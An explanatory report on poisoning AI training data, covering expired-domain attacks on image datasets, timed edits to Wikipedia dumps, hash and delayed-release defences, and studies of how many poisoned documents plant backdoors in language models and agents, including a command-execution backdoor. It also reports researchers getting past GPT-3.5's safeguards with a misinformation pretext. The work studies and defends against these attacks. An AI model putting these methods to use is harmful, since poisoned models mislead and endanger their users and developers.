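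The count is probably too low because the first test excludes developers who spread a download over several IP addresses and anyone who downloads only part of a dataset. Excluding partial downloads matters most for the largest lists, which few people download in full. Developers mainly use smaller selections from these lists, such as LAION-Aesthetics, which consists almost entirely of pictures from LAION-2B-en.

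### A search for past attacks

Anyone could have carried out this attack for years, so Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now returned different images, which could be signs that someone had.

The researchers had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M and checked every domain that hosted more than ten of its pictures. A comparison that ignores minor changes flagged one domain, whose new owner was a squatter that answered every request with an advertisement. An exact comparison flagged two more, but in both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse and then renewed it, and had saved the pictures in a new format.

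LAION-400M was much harder to search. The researchers had no original files, only embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model had computed from each picture. By August 2022, the embeddings of 183 million pictures, about 45% of the dataset, differed noticeably from the originals, and 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains hosted at least one of these pictures. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found none that looked malicious.

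This makes a large, careless attack on either dataset unlikely. A small attack could have escaped notice, because a few hundred altered pictures on an ordinary domain would have been hidden among 183 million changes, almost none of which anyone examined. The search also covered only two of the ten datasets.

### A simulated attack on LAION-400M

Carlini and colleagues trained a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text, to test whether an attacker could achieve anything without changing the captions. The model turns each picture and caption into an embedding, and training moves the embeddings of matching pairs closer together. To classify a picture, a user compares its embedding with those of the possible labels, such as "apple" or "truck", and picks the closest.

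An attacker who can't rewrite captions can choose among existing ones. For the label "apple", the researchers selected 1,000 captions that contained the word and belonged to pictures on domains available to buy. They paired all 1,000 with one unrelated picture, and training moved that picture's embedding towards text about apples. They did the same for nine other labels, choosing domains that would have cost no more than $1,000 in total.

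In a second test, the researchers tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, block harmless pictures. The filter uses CLIP embeddings to measure how close a picture is to a list of sexual and other unsuitable concepts. The researchers chose ten harmless pictures and paired each with 1,000 captions marked as unsafe in LAION's records.

Because training is expensive, they made these changes in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a single model on it. The model gave the chosen wrong label to 60% of the target pictures, and the filter blocked 90% of the harmless ones (the main text of the paper has "above 90%"). Each target required replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset. All twenty targets together required at most 20,000, half the number an attacker could have controlled for $60 a year.

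Each percentage is based on only ten pictures, with six successes in one case and nine in the other. With six out of ten, the long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The result shows that the attack can work on a dataset of this size without control of the captions, but the sample is too small to estimate reliably how often it works.

A careful developer might also have removed the poison before training. The attack put the same picture behind 1,000 captions, so software that deletes duplicates would have removed most of the copies. The picture also didn't match the captions. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models*, a 2025 paper on a later LAION release, describes how LAION's curators scored each picture against its caption when they built the list. That check came before the swap, but a developer who repeated it on the downloaded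 pictures would probably have caught many of the replacements. An attacker could respond by varying the pictures and choosing ones closer to the captions, but this experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

The same gap exists for text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that Carlini's team didn't follow poisoned text through the extraction and quality filters that determine what enters a language model's training data. For an attack of this kind to work, the altered content has to get into the download and then pass those filters.

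### Hashes against split-view poisoning

The matching defence is for the curator to publish a cryptographic hash of every picture along with its address. The download software computes the hash of the file it receives and keeps the file only if

H(x') = h

where x' is the downloaded file, H is the hash function and h is the value the curator published. If the breeder's old address now returns a truck, the hashes differ and the software discards the truck. The attacker can't craft another picture with the right hash, because no practical way of doing so is known for SHA-256, the function that Carlini and colleagues recommend.

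Hash checks also reject harmless changes, because a hash depends on the exact contents of the file, not on what the picture shows. If the breeder still owns her website but saves the photograph again with stronger compression, it looks the same to a visitor but has a completely different hash. Cropping it, resizing it or uploading a sharper version also changes the hash. In 2023 the researchers downloaded Conceptual Captions 3M again and compared it with the files from 2018. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A developer who required matching hashes would lose the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless, since the search of the same dataset had found no attack.

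A perceptual hash is designed to stay the same when a picture changes slightly, so checking it would keep more pictures that have changed only slightly. COYO-700M includes a perceptual hash for each picture. But an attacker can use adversarial example methods to alter a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so the check would mostly stop people who don't try to evade it.

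Hashes also protect a dataset only if someone checks them. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes (PubFig since version 1.2), but neither had an official download program. The researchers examined the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify hashes. The one for PubFig did so only if the user ran a separate script.

The curators of LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B, Conceptual Captions 3M and Conceptual 12M added SHA-256 hashes of the pictures after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added a verification option to img2dataset. The LAION-400M curators made the hashes optional because, as the researchers put it, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". Three more datasets appeared after the first version of the paper, all without hashes.

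A reviewer for the conference that accepted the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it reveals no new flaw in any security mechanism. The researchers agreed that the attack depends on this gap, but replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade had it. They compared it to well-known software vulnerabilities that programmers know how to prevent but often don't. The reviewer is right that the attack involves no new technique, but a developer deciding whether to trust a download needs to know whether the protection is there.

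### Image lists since 2023

Nobody seems to have repeated the full count of expired domains since then. OffSecML's *Practical Poisoning of Web Scale Training Datasets*, an informal set of notes for security testers, describes a partial recheck in October 2023 and concludes that many people could still gain control of such datasets.

More recent figures measure dead links rather than buyable domains. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports a download from DataComp, another large list of image addresses, in which 76.1% of the 372 million addresses tried returned a file. The other 23.9% includes deleted pictures and servers that refuse crawlers, as well as expired domains. An expired domain that nobody has bought returns nothing, so the buyable share of these addresses must be below 23.9%, and is probably far below.

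*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) compared 1,000 DataComp pictures that no longer downloaded with 1,000 that did. The missing ones were slightly larger on average and matched their captions slightly better, so they weren't just low-quality pictures that a developer would want to discard.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B after links to suspected child sexual abuse material were found in it, and reissued it in 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that 2,236 links were removed for this reason. The revision was meant to address illegal content, and the domains behind the remaining links can still expire.

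Researchers who use the list often check first that each address still works. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, the sampling program sent a short request to each address and kept the ones that responded. This removes dead links, but an attacker's server would respond too.

A curator can avoid the problem by storing the pictures, as *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does. Its curators can distribute copies because the pictures are in the public domain, but copyright prevents this for most photographs on the web.

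### Why a hash can't protect a fresh crawl

A hash can only reveal changes made after it was computed, so hashes protect against split-view poisoning only if they come from the images the curator originally saw. If a dataset's original files no longer exist, images that a domain's new owner substituted before the hashing would pass every check.

A developer who crawls a page for the first time has no earlier hash to check it against. If she has crawled it before, she still can't treat every change as suspicious, because web pages often change for ordinary reasons.

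Website operators who dislike AI crawlers can forward the crawlers' requests to Poison Fountain, a service that replies with invented facts and broken code. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) collected 2,000 of its responses in August 2026 and found that 98% were unique, so a list of known hashes would rarely match a new response.

For fresh crawls, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture and caption only if they appear together on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. They leave the details to future work, and the rule would discard anything that appears on only one website. The NSA advises data users to verify "as much as possible" that a dataset contains no malicious material before ingesting it, which for a fresh crawl means judging the content itself.

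### Predicting when Wikipedia copies an article

Developers nearly always train language models on Wikipedia. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a large public text collection. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but editors often remove vandalism within minutes, and an attacker can't buy an article the way they can buy a domain.

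An attacker who knows when a Wikipedia article will be copied may not need to keep a false sentence in it for long. Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site and offers snapshots, called dumps, instead. If the false sentence is in the article when it is copied, it stays in that dump permanently, even if an editor deletes it from the live page ten minutes later.

In 2022 the procedure was regular enough to predict. Copying of the English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. The software put all articles in order of their identification numbers, divided the list into sections, and ran several copying jobs at once, each working through one section from beginning to end. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, published the progress of each dump live, so anyone could see when it had started. The jobs also ran at about the same speed each time. An article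 copied 9 hours and 40 minutes after the start of one dump would therefore be copied about 9 hours and 40 minutes after the start of the next:

t ≈ t₀ + (t_prev − t₀,prev)

Here t is when the next dump will copy the article, t₀ is when that dump starts, and t_prev and t₀,prev are the corresponding times for the previous dump.

Carlini and colleagues worked out t_prev, which the dumps don't record, from Wikipedia's public list of edits. The software copied each article after the last edit that appears in the previous dump and before the first edit that is missing from it. For a single article, these two edits are often several days apart. Neighbouring articles narrow the range, because each job copies articles in order. For example, if the dump includes a 9:25 edit to one article but not a 9:58 edit to a later article in the same section, the software must have copied every article between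 them after 9:25 and before 9:58.

The researchers drew a straight line through these intervals for each job, which gave one estimated time per article. The estimates were off by at most 27 minutes on average. Using them to predict the next dump added an error of up to about 30 minutes in most cases. Dumps also tended to get slightly faster, so the software usually reached an article a little before the predicted time. With these errors combined, an attacker could expect to time an edit to within an hour.

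### From an hour's uncertainty to 6.5%

The attack fails if the attacker edits an article after the software has copied it, and it can also fail if he edits so early that an editor undoes the change before the copy. To estimate how long bad edits last, Carlini and colleagues collected all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and searched the comments for words that editors use when they undo something. They measured the time between each reversal and the edit before it. About 35% of the reversals came after more than 30 minutes, and about 32% after more than an hour.

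They then calculated the average chance of success over all articles:

A(a) = average over articles of [1 − p_rev] × [1 if t̂ + a ≤ t_low, otherwise 0]

The attacker edits at t̂ + a, where t̂ is the predicted copying time and a is a correction he applies to every article. The true copying time lies between t_low and t_high. The probability that an editor undoes the change before t_high is p_rev.

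Suppose the interval for an article runs from 10:10 to 10:50. If the attacker edits at 10:05, the second bracket is 1. The edit has to survive until 10:50, and about a third of bad edits last that long, so the article adds about 0.33 to the sum. If the attacker edits at 10:20, the article adds nothing, even though the software may not copy it until 10:45. Moving all the edits earlier means fewer articles add nothing, but it gives editors more time to revert them. With the best value of a, the average came to 0.065, or 6.5%.

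The calculation is deliberately conservative about what an attacker could achieve. It counts any doubtful edit as too late, assumes that editors have until the latest possible copying time to undo an edit, and allows only one attempt per article. It also includes only edits that somebody undid, so a subtle falsehood that nobody noticed would do better than the figure suggests. The researchers did favour the attacker by choosing the best correction after seeing the results, but they don't consider this a major problem because a real attacker could estimate the correction from older dumps.

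The 6.5% figure is more useful as the chance that a single well-timed edit gets into the dump, about one in fifteen, than as a share of the encyclopedia, which is how later writers sometimes quote it. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for instance, says that an attacker can modify 6.5% of English Wikipedia. That would require editing every article, and Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on vandals would stop the attacker long before then. Someone who edits 100 articles could expect six or seven of the edits to get into the dump. Whether so few would affect a language model depends on how many poisoned documents it takes, not on their share of Wikipedia.

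Of 35 non-English Wikipedias, 22 had higher estimated exposure than the English one, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy and change less between dumps, so the copying times are easier to predict. Developers who train models in these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because they have less other text to use.

The researchers made no edits because they considered it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia for a study. Their estimate is therefore based entirely on records of past edits, and nobody has shown how quickly editors would notice a coordinated attack.

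### Random order and delayed release

Frontrunning works only if the attacker knows when the software will copy an article and the software copies it before an editor reverts the malicious edit. Carlini and colleagues propose two defences, one for each condition.

Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order. The attacker would then have to keep his edit in place for the whole dump to be sure of success. The share of articles protected would be

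1 − Δ/T

where Δ is the time editors take to undo a bad edit and T is the length of the dump. With an average of 2.5 hours for Δ and 24 hours for T, this is about 90%.

The remaining 10% isn't comparable with the 6.5% estimated for Wikipedia without any defence, so the higher figure doesn't mean that random order would make things worse. The 6.5% is a minimum that counts every doubtful case as a failure for the attacker, while the 10% is the chance that an edit lasting an average time is in place when the software arrives. An attacker who could predict the copying time to the minute would succeed far more often than either figure. Random order would prevent such predictions, but these figures can't show how much it would reduce successful attacks.

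Alternatively, Wikimedia could copy each article, wait a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time before publishing the copy. It would have to ignore changes by other users, or attackers could delete true sentences during the wait. According to the researchers, editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day wait would cut the share of bad edits that remain in the published copy from 50% to 10%. This is the stronger defence because it works even if the attacker knows the exact copying time.

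Neither defence helps much when nobody is watching the article. An attacker can choose obscure subjects or languages with few editors, use extra accounts to restore a removed edit, or write something false that looks like a normal contribution.

### Wikipedia's dumps in 2026

Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out. The foundation has since rebuilt much of the dump system, apparently for other reasons. *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker, records a January 2026 decision to publish a new set of files and drop the mid-month dump. The engineers recommend the new files as more stable and don't mention poisoning in their discussion. In another Phabricator entry, *SQL metadata files problem*, an engineer confirms that database files that used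 to appear on the 1st and 20th now appear only on the 1st.

A monthly schedule gives an attacker fewer chances but doesn't make them harder to predict. The old system also still exists. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page marks its XML text files as deprecated, but according to the January entry, the engineers have no plan to remove one of the most useful, which contains the current text of all articles. As long as the software copies those articles in numerical order, the 2022 prediction method should still work on that file.

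Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) describes software that builds the new files from a database table of page revisions instead of working through the articles one by one. The effect on frontrunning depends on how the software chooses the last revision to include. If it used the same cutoff time for every page, an attacker who knew that time would not need estimates, but would have to make all the edits at once. If it held revisions back until editors had reviewed them, this would amount to the delay Carlini's team proposed.

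Each new export also comes with SHA-256 hashes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). Developers can use them to confirm that a download is complete and unaltered, but not to find false sentences that were already in the export.

Developers can now also keep a copy of Wikipedia up to date without waiting for a dump. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, offers a feed of every change as it happens. The feed would deliver both a malicious edit and its removal within moments of each being made. A developer could apply the delayed-release defence without any change at Wikimedia. They would stop adding new edits a day before training, but keep applying removals by trusted editors until training starts.

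## How many poisoned documents a language model needs to learn a backdoor

An attacker who times edits to Wikipedia well may get a few false statements into a snapshot, and one who buys expired domains may control thousands of web pages. Whether either attacker can change a language model depends on how much poisoned text that takes. Researchers used to express this amount as a percentage of the training data. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work on backdoors mostly assumed that the attacker could poison at most 5% of the data, since a larger share might alert the developer.

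Researchers assumed that attackers could poison a smaller share of the data in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, mostly assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the tokens.

If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models are harder to poison because developers train them on more text. A 0.1% share of 12 billion tokens is 12 million tokens, or about 7,100 documents of 1,680 tokens each. The same share of 260 billion tokens is about 155,000 documents.

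### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor grows with the dataset. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research found makes the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained each version three times with different random seeds, for a total of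 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make a model output gibberish after a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. To build a poisoned document, the researchers took up to 1,000 characters from the beginning of a text in the Pile, added the trigger, and then added 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary. They chose gibberish because they could test for it during pretraining. They could measure a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests only after the model had learned to refuse them.

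They measured success by perplexity, which is high for text that a language model finds improbable:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ ln p_k )

Here T is the number of tokens in the text and p_k is the probability of token k given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1%, the perplexity is 100. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

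With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The lowest number tested that worked was 250, so the minimum for this attack lies somewhere between 100 and 250.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares this fixed amount with the number of documents that a 0.1% share would require.

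| Model | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% | 3,600 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

From the smallest dataset to the largest, the poisoned share falls by a factor of 43, yet the attack works about equally well.

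Larger models also learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution by clean text. Model size and dataset size grow together across the four standard runs, so those runs can't separate the two effects. The extra runs on half and double the data isolate the effect of dilution, because the model stays the same while the amount of clean text varies fourfold. These runs also gave similar results, probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger, just as the clean cat pictures contained no yellow square.

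### Poison density and order

A training program updates a model's parameters once per batch of examples. Souly's team wanted to know whether it matters how the poisoned documents are spread over the batches, but training dozens more models from scratch would have cost too much. They instead resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had released copies saved throughout its training.

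These tests used a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. The researchers inserted the trigger at a random point in a text and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. The attack success rate was the percentage of outputs that switched to German after the trigger.

When the researchers varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, the attack had similar success rates on models trained on the same number of poisoned examples. Whether every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch contained poison also made little difference. But when poison filled half of a batch instead of a tenth, the model needed more poisoned examples in total. The researchers suspect that a model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so a hundred poisoned examples in one batch would have less effect than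 a hundred spread over ten. Documents planted by an outsider would normally be spread across batches anyway.

To test whether the order of the training data matters, researchers took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches and trained each on batches containing only poisoned examples. After four batches, all three had learned the backdoor well, however much clean text they had already seen. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250. The density of the poison probably explains part of the difference, but the two figures also come from different backdoors and training set-ups. In these experiments, the required number stays roughly constant when the amount of clean data changes, but not when the attack changes.

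Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poison had been distributed, but the researchers tested only three distributions, too few to find a pattern.

### The same test in fine-tuning

Souly's team then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public chatbot model, on a mixture of ordinary instructions, harmful questions with refusals, and poisoned examples in which a trigger followed the harmful question and the answer complied. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

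success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, reaching an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Other formulas would fit about as well, so these figures are rough, but the increase is tiny compared with the hundredfold growth in data.

The researchers repeated the German experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

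The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. When the researchers raised the service's learning-rate setting sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 90 to 20. The order of the training data also mattered. On Llama, when all the poisoned examples came first, fine-tuning on 100,000 further clean examples reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. Placing at least 100 poisoned examples at the end worked well with a constant learning rate, but failed when the learning rate shrank towards the end of training, as it does in many training runs.

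### Claims that go beyond the experiment

The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* bases its general rule about the number of poisoned samples on this experiment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is more careful, noting that the pretraining backdoor produced gibberish and didn't steal data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

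Applying these results to models much larger than 13 billion parameters is an extrapolation. The number of poisoned documents required showed no sign of rising across the four model sizes tested, which favours the attacker. But no model was trained on more than about 40 tokens per parameter, and many developers train for longer than that.

The figure of 250 also counts documents in the training data, not on the web, because Souly's team put the poison directly into the data. If a developer's sampling and filters let through one in ten of an attacker's pages, the attacker has to publish 2,500 to get 250 into training. A filter that removes text with high perplexity can easily catch random tokens. Zhang and colleagues expect such filters to catch some gibberish, but think poison written in ordinary English would pass most of them.

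### Survival through post-training

Before releasing a pretrained model as a chatbot, developers normally fine-tune it on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. An attacker who can only poison the web needs a backdoor that survives this post-training.

Souly and colleagues tested the German backdoor against simulated safety training by fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. On Pythia, 2,000 examples cut it to almost zero. The researchers say they haven't demonstrated an attack that survives realistic post-training, though a later paper on poisoned agents credits them with doing so.

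Zhang's team designed their experiment to answer this question. They trained five models, with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and then post-trained them as chatbots on clean data. The poisoned documents looked like conversations between a user and an assistant. The researchers formatted them in the styles of five existing chatbots, none of which matched the format used later in post-training, because a real attacker wouldn't know that format. They tested four attacks with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned:

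| Attack | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Repeat the private text in the prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models under a handcrafted attack |
| Answer harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Favour a product or a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

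The last attack used 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons. One model answered that California is larger than Texas. The attack has no trigger, so it affects everyone who asks the question.

The failure to produce harmful answers may be due more to the models' limitations than to the defence. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text instead of refusing, and Zhang's team suggest that they may not have been capable enough to learn the intended behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier found that backdoors could survive safety training, but they had inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning after pretraining.

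Zhang's team also tested the gibberish attack with smaller shares of poisoned data. The attack clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, which is a million tokens in a dataset of 100 billion. They don't report clear success at the next lower dose, 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. Souly's 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, which is between these two doses, so the comparison doesn't show whether the 250-document backdoor would survive post-training, even for gibberish. Zhang's experiment also couldn't show whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the data, because every model had the same amount of training data.

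### False medical claims without a trigger

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tried to make models give harmful medical information in response to ordinary prompts. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write false articles, and got around its safeguards by claiming the articles would help fight misinformation. The articles averaged 600 tokens, and 50,000 of them cost less than $100. Some recommended ineffective treatments, and others played down the risks of a procedure.

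The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens, and models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion. For six of the smaller models, false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens. The researchers tested the models by giving them short openings, such as a medical term followed by "treatment" or "risks", and judging hundreds of the resulting passages by hand.

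*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, reports that the same researchers also tried poisoning a much smaller share of the training data, 0.001%. This increased harmful completions by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same. At 600 tokens per article, that share is about 520 articles in the smaller dataset or 1,750 in the larger one. The effect is far weaker than that of the gibberish backdoor, but the attacker doesn't have to deliver a trigger.

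False medical claims also differ from a backdoor because ordinary text contains many correct statements about common illnesses that contradict them. More clean text might therefore dilute medical misinformation even if it doesn't dilute a backdoor. Testing this would take more than one small dose, and Souly's experiments don't cover attacks without a trigger.

Alber's team also built a screen that checks medical claims in the model's output against a database of known relationships between illnesses, drugs and procedures. According to the review, the screen caught 91.9% of harmful outputs. It doesn't remove the poison from the model, and it works only in fields where such a database exists.

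### Harmful actions by agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a user's machine. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice when the trigger appeared.

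The team compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which may already be in the user's request. After all post-training, the largest agent issued the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% of prompts with the rare string. In single attempts, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command.

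With the file path, the success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. All three were trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so the larger models were more vulnerable to the same number and share of poisoned documents. This fits the idea that larger models learn more from each poisoned example.

The form of the poison mattered even more. The successful documents were texts such as technical manuals and notes on software changes, which described the harmful command in plain prose as the normal response to the trigger. When the poison consisted of sample conversations where an assistant issued the command, the largest agent's success rate with the file path was only 3.2%.

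The 0.1% dose was roughly 500,000 short documents. Hu's team also tried much smaller doses, usually with less clean data for the smaller models. With 250 documents, the success rate was 0.0% in all five settings. The table shows their rare-string results for larger document counts.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoned share | Success after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
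| 0.6 billion parameters | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither the count nor the share predicts these results. With 50,000 documents, the success rate ranges from 0.6% to 20.8%, and the highest share gives the lowest of the three rates. Chance may explain much of the variation, because each row is a single run. In the main experiment, three runs of the largest model that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 3.8% to 20.0% with the rare string.

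The zeros at 250 documents are consistent with Souly's result. Hu's documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained only about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth as many as Souly used. Hu's team also tested a more complicated behaviour and measured it after post-training. But even with 2,500 documents, which contained about as many tokens as Souly's 250, the success rate didn't exceed 1.4%. To make a deployed agent reliably take a harmful action, an attacker would probably need far more than 250 documents, at least with the methods and model sizes tested so far.

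### When clean data helps the attacker

*SilentCall* (2026) more clearly tests whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset, though in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a public model, 161 times to make hidden calls to software tools. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the dataset. Success became common at around 1,000 poisoned examples.

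This supports Souly's finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but the number here is more than ten times the 50 to 90 examples that made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German. The amount of clean data also varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly's fine-tuning tests.

With too little clean data, the model made the unwanted tool calls even without the trigger, so a developer could notice the problem in ordinary testing. The attacker therefore had to use enough poisoned examples to install the backdoor, but no more than the number of clean examples.

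*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports cases in which adding clean data made a backdoor work. Several models, including an image classifier, failed to learn a reliable backdoor from a small set of poisoned examples alone, but learned it when they trained on a mix of those examples and clean ones with the same task and format.

For example, if the cat-and-dog classifier is fine-tuned on a small set containing only cats with yellow squares labelled "dog", the label could depend on the square, the animal or the background. Adding ordinary cats labelled "cat" leaves the square as the best explanation. A model may therefore learn the backdoor only when the data also includes clean examples. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone may find no backdoor, even though the same batch would produce one in the full dataset.

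## Adversarial examples placed in training data

The NSA's list of threats to AI data includes attackers who introduce "adversarial examples into datasets that, while subtle, can evade correct classification". Researchers normally use "adversarial example" to mean an input to a finished model. When a picture is in a training set, there is no finished model for it to fool, because training is still fitting the model's parameters to the picture's label.

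The guidance doesn't specify which datasets it refers to. The accompanying advice to clean data before training suggests training data, in which case the attack is poisoning and the altered pictures do harm by changing the model's parameters. If the guidance refers instead to test data or the inputs of a deployed model, it describes ordinary evasion, in which the pictures do harm by escaping classification.

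The same altered picture can be used for evasion or poisoning. Suppose an attacker computes a small change that makes an existing classifier label a photograph of a dog "fish". Sending the picture to that classifier is an evasion attack. If the attacker posts it online instead, a developer may collect it, label it "dog" and train a new model on it. The picture then links features that networks associate with fish to the label "dog". This works as poisoning only if the new model detects features similar to those the original classifier detects, and those features still conflict with the label during training.

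### A clean-label attack on one photograph

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) studies attackers who want a particular input misclassified but can't alter it. In one example, a retailer wants an organisation's spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer can't rewrite those emails, but it can send its own to people in the organisation and wait for these to enter the filter's training data.

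For images, suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a certain photograph of a fish, t, as a dog. He takes an ordinary photograph of a dog, b, and computes a poisoned picture, p:

p = the picture x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β × ‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of features the network computes just before its final layer. The first term is small when the poison's features match those of the fish. The second is small when the poison's pixels match those of the dog, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The search alternates between a step towards the fish's features and a step back towards the dog's pixels.

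A person who labels the poison image sees a dog and labels it "dog", so checking the labels reveals nothing wrong. But a network trained on clean data would classify the image as a fish, so Shafahi and colleagues also call it an adversarial example.

The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. If w is the list of weights for the dog score, the scores of the poison and the fish differ by

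w·f(p) − w·f(t) = w·(f(p) − f(t))

This difference is close to zero when the features nearly match. Training raises the poison's dog score until the model classifies it as a dog, and the fish's dog score rises with it. The fish photograph isn't in the training set, so no label corrects its score directly. When someone later submits the unaltered fish photograph, the model classifies it as a dog.

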